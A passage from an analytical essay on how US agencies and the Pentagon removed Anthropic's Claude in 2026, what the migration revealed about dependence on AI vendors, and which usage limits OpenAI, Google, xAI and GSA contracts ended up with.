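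Several civilian agencies acted that same Friday. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department messages told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and by the end of that week Treasury staff could no longer use Anthropic's models. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had given Claude to all its staff only in December. On the same Friday as the other agencies, HHS said it would switch Claude off.

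The Pentagon took far longer. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told senior leaders in a memo dated March 6 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using them on defense work. The BBC reported on October 5, 220 days after Trump's order, that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to the Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

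Part of the explanation is probably that the Pentagon depended on Claude and the civilian agencies didn't, but the two groups also had different orders. Trump told every agency to stop immediately, then allowed six months for agencies "like the Department of War" that were already using Claude. A civilian agency that took the full six months might have looked disloyal, and the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency made a point of announcing their decisions on X. But in March, one federal agency's chief information officer told Reuters, in a story that Air Force Times carried, that the agency would phase Claude out slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline.

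Cutting off access to Claude is also much easier than replacing what people used it for. HHS asked its employees what depended on Claude only after it had announced the cutoff. The civilian uses FedScoop found in agencies' AI inventories were mostly modest. Commerce Department staff wrote analytical reports and made charts with Claude, a national laboratory in Idaho was testing it for coding, and Customs and Border Protection had Anthropic as one of several vendors for summarizing documents. An office can delay such work for a few weeks or do it another way. But the agencies' orders don't record what got worse afterwards, so a quick exit may mean Claude mattered little or leaders accepted a loss nobody measured.

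The comparison was clean for only 27 days, because on March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and civilian agencies could lawfully go back to Claude.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, falls between the two groups because it does national security work but belongs to the Energy Department. On March 2 it told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. It could do that because the work could wait, perhaps since some of it was research on AI itself. US Central Command had gone to war with Iran two days earlier and couldn't pause its planning.

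Some defense start-ups also moved within days. Alexander Harstrick, a partner at the investment firm J2 Ventures, said that 10 of the firm's companies had backed off Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A small company that depends on Pentagon contracts could lose nearly all its income by keeping Claude, so it would leave quickly even if leaving disrupted its work. How fast an organization drops a vendor depends on the penalty for staying as well as on how much it needs the product.

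### A deadline that moved twice

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's original six-month period would have ended on August 27, and Davies's March memo moved the end date to September 2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that she issued a second memo on April 2, which restarted the 180 days and moved the end date to September 29. The second memo was nearly identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

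Lin's order probably explains the second memo. A week before that memo, she had blocked the supply-chain-risk designation in her case but expressly allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers. By issuing a new memo without the phrase "supply-chain risk", Davies could order the same removal in a way that was easier to defend in court. If so, most of the 33-day delay is not evidence that Claude was hard to remove. 정 gives a more technical reason for the delay, that Claude was in several systems, and puts it at about two months, although the end of August and October 5 are only five weeks apart.

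Much of the time went to paperwork. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on May 21, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a formal notice on July 9, after 98 of the 180 days had passed. The laboratory asked them to find every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that learned of the deadline from this notice had 54 days to do both. The technical work therefore took less than the full seven months, at least in that part of the department.

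Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Breitbart in late August that the department had deleted "over 90%" of Anthropic's software, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. On September 10 he told reporters that "about 90%" had moved, as Vincent reported. The removal may have stalled, or the first figure may have covered all systems and the second only classified ones. Michael didn't specify what he was counting either time. If he was counting systems, the last tenth could easily have included the hardest ones to change.

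### Forecasts from one month to eighteen

In March 2026, forecasts of how long it would take to remove Claude varied widely, mainly because they covered different tasks. Scientific American reported that installing another model would take minutes, while Bloomberg Government reported an estimate from the CDAO's Cameron Stanley for the start of a much larger move. The longest forecast came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, who had helped the military adopt chatbots.

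| Who | Forecast | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source close to Palantir | Simple | Swapping the model itself | Possibly right, but the swap was a small part of the work |
| Stanley | More than a month | Starting to move off Claude in the Iran operations | Consistent with the outcome |
| Unattributed estimate cited by Ticong | Three months or longer | Finding and deploying a replacement | About right for Maven, if Michael's account is correct |
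| Hegseth and Davies | Six months | Removing all Anthropic products | About seven months |
| Unnamed contractor | Months | Recertifying systems built on Claude | Consistent with the outcome |
| Saunders | 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system that replaces an old one | The department finished sooner |

Hegseth and Davies were giving orders, and staff tend to take as long as they are allowed, so their six-month figure was partly self-fulfilling.

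Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months looks too pessimistic, but the Pentagon may never have had to do what he described. In Maven, only the model changed, and Palantir's approved environment stayed in place. His estimate might have been about right if the department had replaced Maven itself.

Stanley's remark in mid-March implies that Maven's move from Claude began no earlier than mid-April. On June 8, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. On September 10, Michael said that Maven had moved "months ago", which should mean by early July at the latest. If Maven was among the systems still in testing in June, it switched roughly 14 to 19 weeks after Trump's order, and the migration took at most 12 weeks. That is longer than the one-month migration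 in the bargaining example and shorter than the six-month one. This estimate depends heavily on Michael's word.

### The work of taking Claude out

Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to replace Claude. Users had also made their own agents for sifting large amounts of data, and developers resented losing them. These are the investments in one supplier that Williamson's theory predicts, and they had built up within about 16 months of Claude's arrival on the secret network.

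Davies's memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, but Claude wasn't necessarily in all of them. Many contractors didn't know where they were using it. Software companies buy from and partner with one another, so a firm can use an application for years without knowing that it calls one of Anthropic's models. Breaking Defense points out that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complex. An agency without one can't estimate its own dependence or report it to Congress.

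It was also unclear which uses of Claude contractors had to stop. Government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there would not bar a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Pentagon could forbid this separately, and Davies's first memo seems to have done so. Code that Claude wrote before the ban may still be running, so "off Claude" most plausibly means only that no Anthropic model now answers requests on the department's systems.

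New models also needed security approval, and their users needed retraining. Lauren Kahn had feared that staff would miss the new models' mistakes. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the Pentagon hasn't published error rates for Claude or its replacements.

Meanwhile, one official told Reuters in March that some staff had gone back to using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task they had previously given to Claude. This is one of the few public observations of D in the bargaining model, the value of the work done during a migration. It suggests that the work got slower but that people still knew how to do it.

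Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. An IT contractor said that career technical staff "hate this move because they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor thought Claude was the best model and complained that Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Some staff delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

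Such resistance is ambiguous evidence of dependence. It shows that some users expected to lose something by switching, but it also made the removal slower than necessary. Reuters relied mostly on anonymous sources, and staff who didn't mind the change had less reason to talk to a reporter. One senior official sympathized with the developers but said they shouldn't rely on a single tool.

Contractors also had to guess whether the ban would last. They could move fully to a rival or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Waiting looked more reasonable while Anthropic might still win both of its lawsuits. Reuters reported that the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company on September 25, four days before the deadline.

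### Was Claude still in Maven?

Michael said that "all" of the Maven or Palantir work had moved months before September. But the BBC's sources said in early October that Maven had been using Claude as recently as the week before. 정, summarizing the BBC's report, says Maven used Claude to sort and analyze information, but doesn't say when that work ended.

Both accounts could be true if "transitioned" meant that ChatGPT and Grok had become the normal choice while Claude remained available. Engineers replacing an important component often run the old one alongside the new one for a while. Michael described how Maven's users compared the models, so the replacements were evidently running by September, but he didn't say that anyone had switched Claude off.

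Maven's users may also have moved off Claude at different times. All 11 combatant commands use Maven, on more than one network, and each command has its own workflows. A command with many custom agents could have kept Claude until the September 29 deadline, which fell in the week the BBC's sources referred to. Michael might have meant the main version, and the sources a smaller one.

One side may have been wrong. Michael was defending a policy he had helped to make, and slow progress on the department's best-known AI system would have embarrassed him. The BBC's sources could have been using "Maven" loosely for other Palantir software, or repeating outdated information. The most likely explanation is still that most of Maven's work had moved by the summer and that some users kept Claude until the end.

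The reason a command kept Claude matters more for dependence than the date. Keeping it as a spare that hardly anyone opened would be a sensible precaution. But if a command kept Claude because ChatGPT and Grok couldn't do some task well enough, it still depended on Anthropic seven months after the order to leave. Palantir's records of how many requests went to each model every week could show which was the case.

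The exemptions could also show where offices depended on Claude. Davies wrote that she alone could grant them, and only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists". Offices requesting one also had to submit a risk management plan. Each approved request would be a signed statement that an office had no substitute for Claude for a named task. It isn't publicly known whether she approved any.

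### Reliance on a single model

Michael said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. "Every month this industry changes," he told reporters, according to Vincent. This risk differs from the sabotage he warned of in his March memo because it exists even when the vendor is loyal.

His admission deserves some weight because he was criticizing his own department. But it also helped him explain the policy of using several vendors, so it wasn't purely against his interest. Stanley's forecast and the accreditation record both support what he admitted.

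Michael's claim that users prefer the replacements is weaker. He said that people who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and that they found Grok much faster than either. He cited no survey or test. Models on the Pentagon's systems don't change after delivery, and the department was unlikely to install new versions of Claude while removing it. Users were therefore probably comparing recent releases from OpenAI and xAI with a Claude model from the winter or earlier. Grok's speed is also little evidence of its accuracy, which the contractor complained about in March.

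Even so, he may well be right about the users. AI models improve a lot in six months, and a rival that was "just behind" in February could easily have passed an old version of Claude by September. In the bargaining model, this would mean that the lasting gap in quality, V − S, fell to zero while the Pentagon was migrating. That fits fairly well with the optimistic prediction that each new generation of models gives a buyer another chance to leave.

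### Wanting Mythos during the ban

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were trying to get Anthropic's next model. On April 7, five days after Davies's second memo, the company announced Project Glasswing, a program that uses its unreleased Mythos model to defend computer systems. It briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access. The NSA and NASA reportedly used Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use it, according to news coverage in the California court file.

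The NSA is the awkward case because it is part of the Pentagon, and Davies had ordered all of the department's components to remove Anthropic's products. Within weeks, the NSA was reportedly installing a new one, Mythos. The agency may have had an exemption, or its lawyers may have read the order narrowly. Either way, someone there evidently valued Mythos enough to pursue it despite the order.

This fits the NSA's work of looking for weaknesses in software, a task at which the best closed models are far ahead of the alternatives. Several companies can supply a model that summarizes 50 reports decently, but perhaps only one has a model that can find a particular flaw, and an analyst who switched to another would miss it. A government can therefore do without a vendor for most of its work and still depend on it for a few tasks.

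The NSA may have tried Mythos simply because it was free. Anthropic committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers", and agencies will try a free product from almost any vendor. Using Mythos for a few weeks is adoption, and it would become dependence only if the NSA came to rely on what the model found. The court file doesn't cover how much the agency used the model.

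Government officials were still disagreeing publicly about Anthropic in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company was "back on the right side". *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michael replied the next day that the company was still a supply-chain risk. Lutnick didn't say that any agency needed Anthropic, so his remark is better evidence of improving political relations than of dependence. But it makes the removal harder to interpret as a test of dependence, because officials who expected a reconciliation had a reason to delay.

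### What the signals showed in February

The outcome lets us test the public signals in retrospect. Suppose that in the last week of February 2026, just before the ban, an outsider had tried to work out how much the Pentagon relied on Claude.

| Signal | What was public at the time | Did it point to Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| User counts | More than a million people had used GenAI.mil, which offered only Gemini | No |
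| Reports of use | Unnamed sources said the military had used Claude in the Venezuela raid | Yes, but not how much it mattered |
| Accreditation | Claude was the only model known to be working on classified networks | Yes |
| Contract awards | The CDAO had committed about $2 million to each of four vendors | No |
| Budget lines | No separate line for language models | No |
| Court records | None, since Anthropic sued on March 9 | No |

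Someone who ranked vendors by number of users would have put Google first, might have left Anthropic off the list, and would have wrongly expected a ban on Anthropic to pass almost unnoticed. The contract records were less misleading but no more useful, because they made four vendors look equally important.

Press reports did better, naming the right vendor and reaching roughly the right conclusion. By late February, newspapers had connected Claude with Palantir and a real operation, and an unnamed official had told Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly. But these reports appeared because the Pentagon and Anthropic were already fighting, and there may be no such leaks about a vendor on good terms with its customer.

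Accreditation was the best of the official signals, but only when it was measured by the number of models that Maven's users could actually open. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI had that week become the second company approved for classified use. Adding the 2025 approval of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud could have brought the count of approvals to three, which would suggest that Claude was easy to replace. But Maven's users could open only one model, and the slow start to the move confirmed that this lower count was the better guide.

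Even the lower count would not have shown how much harm losing a vendor would do. GenAI.mil also had a single vendor in February, so the same method would have rated dependence on Google as high as dependence on Anthropic, although losing a memo-writing tool harms an office much less than losing part of its intelligence analysis harms a command. An outsider needed to know both how many substitutes there were and what the tools were used for. Neither fact would have helped much in choosing between forecasts of three months and 18 months.

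The best signal is also easy to pick once the outcome is known, and with only one case, accreditation might have done well by luck. A fairer test would be to record now what each signal implies about another vendor, such as Google on GenAI.mil, and compare those predictions with what happens if the Pentagon ever removes that vendor.

### One vendor and the group

The Pentagon depended on Claude in the short run. Its leaders called Anthropic a threat to national security, then kept the company's model on their networks during a war. With about seven months' notice, they could leave, and no serious failure has been reported publicly. The department's dependence on this one vendor therefore varied largely with how much warning it had.

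The case doesn't show what would have happened if Claude had disappeared overnight. Reuters' sources said in March that it was still in use, and it probably kept running in most places until a substitute was ready. The removal therefore shows roughly how long a migration takes, but very little about how much work suffers without a model. The replacements have also faced lighter demands. The 38 days of strikes that Admiral Brad Cooper described to Congress would have ended in early April, before the move had properly begun. ChatGPT and Grok weren't tested in the war with Iran, though they may be just as good in a campaign of that size.

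The removal also did not test the Pentagon's reliance on frontier vendors as a group, because the department replaced one vendor with several others. Almost the only evidence of people working without any frontier model comes from the staff who returned to Excel, and they had used Claude for a year or two at most.

Leaving Anthropic was also possible only because other companies were willing to take its place. On the morning of the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits on how the military could use AI, according to Michigan Public. By that night his company had a deal for classified work. The seven months it took to replace Claude don't show what would have happened if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused to supply the Pentagon without those limits, because it would then have had no frontier model to move to.

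## Terms won and lost before and after adoption

Useful public signals of dependence should help predict the terms an agency and its vendors end up with. Between January and October 2026, the government and its AI vendors fought over several of these terms, and enough of the results became public to compare them with how far adoption had gone at the time.

| Date | Who wanted what | Adoption at the time | Result |
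|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Claude was new to secret networks | The Pentagon accepted, by Anthropic's account |
| January 9, 2026 | Hegseth: "any lawful use" language in every AI contract | Claude had been on secret networks for 14 months | Ordered, with a deadline of July 8 |
| February 27 | The Pentagon: an end to Anthropic's two limits | Claude was Maven's only language model | Anthropic refused and lost the work |
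| February 27 | OpenAI: limits on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions | ChatGPT was not yet in Maven | "All lawful purposes", with conditions |
| March 2 | OpenAI: an explicit limit on domestic surveillance | The same | The Pentagon agreed |
| March 6 | GSA: an irrevocable license and no refusals based on vendor policy | Civilian agencies had had near-free offers for seven months | GSA dropped both in June |
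| April 27 | The Pentagon: Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose | 1.2 million people had used GenAI.mil, then all Gemini | Google accepted |
| Late April | Members of Congress: legal limits on military AI | The same | Nothing close to passing |
| June 6 | The White House: no vendor able to disable a system the forces rely on | Maven had been through a war | Now presidential policy |
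| September 28 | GSA: the right to suspend a model at any time | Agencies could choose among several vendors | In the final clause |

### What OpenAI obtained

In his January strategy memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the acquisition office 180 days to write the standard language, and LexBlog noted that the Pentagon had not yet released it. The memo also made later limits more disruptive by pushing adoption. According to the Department of War, officials will review the funding of any military exercise that doesn't make meaningful use of AI, and will decide which AI projects to fund based largely on usage and impact figures.

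OpenAI published part of its classified agreement, so outsiders can examine it more closely than the other vendors' deals. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) first lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It then bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control, the limit would seem to disappear.

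OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed. The published text cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control has no date. The June White House memorandum ordered an update of that directive by early September. If the new version is looser, OpenAI and the Pentagon could read the contract differently.

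The first version of the agreement also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open how much monitoring was allowed. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and some users canceled ChatGPT and moved to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI might make lawful surveillance possible, TechRadar reported.

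On March 2, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced an added term that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The restriction covers personal data that the government buys. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that the two sides had agreed on the language but hadn't formally signed it.

Amodei had cited purchased data as an example of something the law allows but shouldn't. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for insisting on a limit of this kind, then within days accepted a version of it from OpenAI. It may have done so because it was short of vendors. Claude was being removed from Maven, a war had just begun, and losing OpenAI as well would have left xAI as the only remaining frontier vendor known to have a classified deal.

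The Pentagon may also have given up very little by accepting the limit. OpenAI says the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for incidental surveillance. If analysts bought phone-location records to follow a foreign agent in Chicago, and the records included 50,000 Americans who were nearby, the Pentagon could say that it was not deliberately tracking any of them. The addition is a real gain over the first version, but it is probably narrower than what Anthropic wanted.

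OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This is the most useful promise for questions of timing, because it would mean that terms could still be set before adoption at the agencies where surveillance matters most. But the promise isn't in the contract language OpenAI quoted, and The Intercept (2026) criticized the company's muddled messages that week. OpenAI's statement also doesn't mention Microsoft, which had been offering OpenAI's models in its top-secret cloud for more than a year.

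OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs the models in the cloud with its own filters, which it can update, and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic might interfere with a system in use, or with the June memorandum's rule against vendors being able to block or degrade such a system. The government may consider OpenAI's filters known and approved, or the two sides may have changed the arrangement since. ChatGPT was in Maven by September, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI's filters run there.

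### What Google and xAI accepted

Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on April 27 to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The contract is classified, so outsiders know its wording only through unnamed sources. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* repeats a report that the two sides agreed the technology shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the source also said that Google has no veto over what the government does. The agreed limits therefore state an intention that Google has little means of enforcing.

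Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its own. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) therefore describes Google's contract as more permissive.

The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 Google employees had signed an open letter against such a deal, published hours before news of the deal broke. Staff protests had pushed Google out of Project Maven in 2018, but this time the company could point out that its rivals had already agreed. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon as having accepted similar terms, and adds that Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing.

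In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms. A company can refuse to build a particular product without anyone's agreement, but once it has sold a general-purpose model, it needs the buyer's cooperation to keep the model from being used for the same kind of work.

Little is public about xAI's terms beyond the "any lawful use" language. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) confirms only that xAI had a deal for classified work by then. Grok was new to classified networks, so if an early start were enough to win limits, xAI was as well placed as OpenAI to ask for them. It apparently didn't want any, and may have agreed with the Pentagon about who should decide such limits.

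### The civilian rules went the other way

A week after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a contract clause that would have given civilian agencies much of what Hegseth wanted for the Pentagon. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have granted the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose. The license would have lasted only as long as the contract, so "irrevocable" meant the vendor couldn't withdraw the model before the contract ended.

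The draft also specified that the AI "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. It didn't require vendors to retrain their models. A vendor would therefore have had to switch off a filter that blocked, say, requests about tracking a named person, but could have left in place any tendency to refuse that the model had learned in training.

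After companies objected, GSA extended the comment period and then published a new draft on June 17 that dropped both terms (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The new license covered only the purposes and scope of work written into each contract or order. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license (PSC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had complaints about other parts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

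GSA issued the clause in late September, to take effect on October 19. The government got several terms that protect it as a buyer:

- It can suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems.
- It can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety.
- The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers worse.

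Contracting officers may add GSA's AI contract clause to existing contracts as well as new ones, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor's usage policy can therefore limit an agency only where it doesn't contradict the clause.

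Vendors thus defeated a demand at GSA that most of them accepted at the Pentagon, although civilian agencies had been using their products for months. Differences in procedure probably explain much of the difference in outcome. GSA proposed one text for everyone and invited comments, which gave companies that compete for the same customers a common reason to object. In Emerson's terms, the weaker parties joined forces. The Pentagon negotiated with each company separately, and each knew that a rival might accept.

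GSA also gave up little, because an agency that wants a license for every lawful purpose can try to write one into its own order. A civilian office has less reason than a military command to fear that a refusal will interrupt its work.

### Congress and the White House accord

Congress has not yet set its own limits on military AI. In April, Axios judged that it was far from passing any and warned that contracts alone could leave loopholes. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would legally limit the military's use of AI. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, she will have to reintroduce it.

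The yearly defense authorization bill is a more likely route, because Congress nearly always passes one and presidents are reluctant to veto it. Congress usually finishes the bill in December, so the outgoing Republican majority has the main say over the one for fiscal 2027. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will get their first full chance to shape the bill for fiscal 2028. By then analysts will have had ChatGPT and Grok in Maven for more than a year.

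The new majority can get information sooner than it can impose limits. A statute needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, but a committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas by majority vote. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Members could ask for the text of the "any lawful use" clause, Google's classified terms, and a list of tasks that each new limit would interrupt.

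The White House has also asked the companies for commitments. On September 29, vendors and Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration calls AI in general "super intelligence"). On December 3, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI's owner SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

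These commitments concern how companies run themselves, and none restricts what an agency may do with a model. They could still help an agency get better evidence about a vendor's testing. But an auditor who checks OpenAI's internal controls is unlikely to see how a command uses ChatGPT on a secret network.

The June memorandum does address agencies, and the Arms Control Association sees its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" as more cautious than Trump's earlier orders, which avoided such restrictions. The ban adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. The memorandum's provisions on vendors have more force. The White House's order to drop companies that repeatedly act against the policy applies even to contracts where the company is only a subcontractor, so it would cover a vendor that supplies a model through Palantir, as Anthropic once did.

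### Do interchangeable vendors weaken everyone who wants limits?

In the earlier bargaining model, an agency with a nearly equal substitute and a one-month migration loses 129 by leaving its vendor, so it won't accept a limit that does 150 worth of damage to its work. If every vendor insists on the same limit, the agency gains nothing by switching vendors. It would lose 1,440 by working without any of them, or 520 if it has an open-weight model ready, so it would accept the limit.

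The number of vendors therefore matters less than whether at least one of them will sell without the limit. Three companies that all insist on it have as strong a position as one would, but a single rival willing to drop it can undo it for everybody. Something like this happened in 2026, when OpenAI said that several other labs generally shared its prohibitions and asked the Pentagon to offer all of them the same terms. Those terms would have become a minimum if the Pentagon had done so and the labs had held to them, but Google signed a looser contract two months later.

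xAI got its classified approval before OpenAI's deal and is not known to have asked for any limits, so the order of the deals doesn't show each new vendor getting less than the last. Differences in what the vendors wanted explain their terms at least as well as the number of vendors does. Companies that tried to get better terms by agreeing on them among themselves could run into antitrust law.

Wei and Shu welcome the result. They think the state, not its suppliers, should decide what a military AI system may do. They propose that the government own a layer of software between the model and the user that would check each output against the rules, send doubtful cases to a person and keep the logs. These limits would stay in place if the government changed vendors. This is a good answer to the problem of the willing rival, but the agency would write its own rules unless Congress or an outside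 inspector had a say.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further and treats models as commodities. He argues that a government that holds the weights controls the capability, regardless of a vendor's policy or finances. He is right that nobody can withdraw such a model, but he overstates how close open models are to the frontier. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind in December. GSA's new clause doesn't make open-weight models easier to buy, either. It exempts fully open models, whose makers also publish their code and data, from some of the rules on foreign control that contractors must pass down, but the exemption doesn't cover models released with only their weights.

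People who relied on a company to maintain limits on their behalf have the most to lose when vendors are interchangeable. Google's employees are the clearest example. When Google withdrew in 2018, the Pentagon lost a supplier and some months, but in 2026 it would still have had other suppliers.

### What vendors stand to lose

The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to each of the four companies under its 2025 prototype agreements, but Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Nearly all of the threat was to the company's other business, which the government could damage by frightening contractors, cloud partners and private customers.

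Vendors also seem to want government users for reasons other than payment. In September, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude, Anthropic extended its $1-per-user offer to other agencies until October 31, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). The offer brings in little income this year, but Anthropic may hope that agencies will get used to Claude, that the deal will help its reputation, or that it can charge full price later.

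Vendors' exposure to the government probably shaped the Pentagon's terms more than its need for any one vendor did. In February the Pentagon needed Claude about as much as it has ever needed a model, and it still would not give in. Google signed two months later, knowing how Anthropic had been treated. In the bargaining model too, an agency that can impose a loss of 1,000 on a vendor wins concessions even when it would lose 540 by leaving.

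Two cases don't fit this pattern. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms although it expected enormous losses. OpenAI already had a deal, but went back to the Pentagon for a stricter term under pressure from its staff and paying users. A company that sells to hundreds of millions of people can lose money by pleasing the Pentagon as well as by offending it. This gives the public some influence over such vendors, at least while a contract is in the news. An integrator that sells mainly to governments and businesses has much less to fear from canceled subscriptions.

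### How the three predictions did

The prediction drawn from Collingridge was that limits on use come early or hardly at all. The two sets of limits that vendors are known to have won, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, support this, because each dates from before that vendor's models were heavily used on classified networks. As adoption spread, the Pentagon tried to remove limits, Congress passed none, and the White House prohibited only what was already illegal.

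But Google and xAI were also new to classified networks, and they got weak limits or none. Negotiating early may be necessary to win strong limits, but it isn't enough. The harder half of the prediction is mostly untested, because nobody has tried to forbid a use that analysts were known to rely on every day. There is no public evidence that the military was using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run autonomous weapons. Both sides were arguing about future uses, so neither could point to existing work that a ban would stop.

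Emerson and Williamson suggested that a vendor with no rival can keep its limits. Anthropic kept its limits for more than a year, and as late as March 4 Michael thought the two sides were close to a deal. OpenAI got its extra surveillance term in the week when the Pentagon had the fewest alternatives. Strictly speaking, even Anthropic's removal is consistent with the prediction, because the company never gave up its terms while it was the only supplier, and the theory allowed for an exception if the government raised the vendor's losses, as it did here.

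That exception makes the prediction too easy to defend. A government can almost always threaten a domestic company, so a theory that holds only when the government chooses not to will rarely help anyone plan. It is more useful to predict only that a vendor without rivals can keep its usage limits until the buyer's leaders care enough to accept the consequences of a fight.

The optimistic prediction that renewals and new models reopen bargaining has the best record for contracts. The fight with Anthropic grew out of talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. OpenAI's terms came with a new agreement, and Google's came with an amendment that extended Gemini to new networks. Some of this is true by definition, since parties usually change contract terms by signing a new agreement or amendment. GSA's clause is a partial exception because officers can add it to an existing contract.

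None of these terms is known to have followed the release of a new model, and Hegseth's 30-day rule could make that even less likely. If each new model arrives automatically under the old contract, the agency gets the upgrade without a negotiation in which anyone could ask for a test or a limit.

So far the openings have also mostly helped the government, which used them to win broader rights at the Pentagon and better exit terms at GSA. A vendor gained a limit on use in only one of them, and only while its customers were in revolt. The record fits the idea that the predictions hold for different actors, with agencies getting repeated chances to change terms, vendors getting one short chance, and Congress perhaps having one that is slowly closing.

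### How much so few cases can prove

The table has ten rows but far fewer independent cases. The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close to a single case, because they came within nine weeks, under the same officials, and each company knew how the previous dispute had ended. If Hegseth and Amodei had reached a compromise in February, OpenAI might never have had its rushed deal, and Google might have asked for more.

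Adoption also changed at the same time as other conditions. Between February and April the Pentagon added users, gained vendors, went to war and punished one company as a warning to others. Any of these could explain why Google got looser terms than OpenAI, and the record gives no way to separate their effects. The public deals are probably unusual as well, since a vendor that quietly obtained audit rights would have had little reason to announce it.

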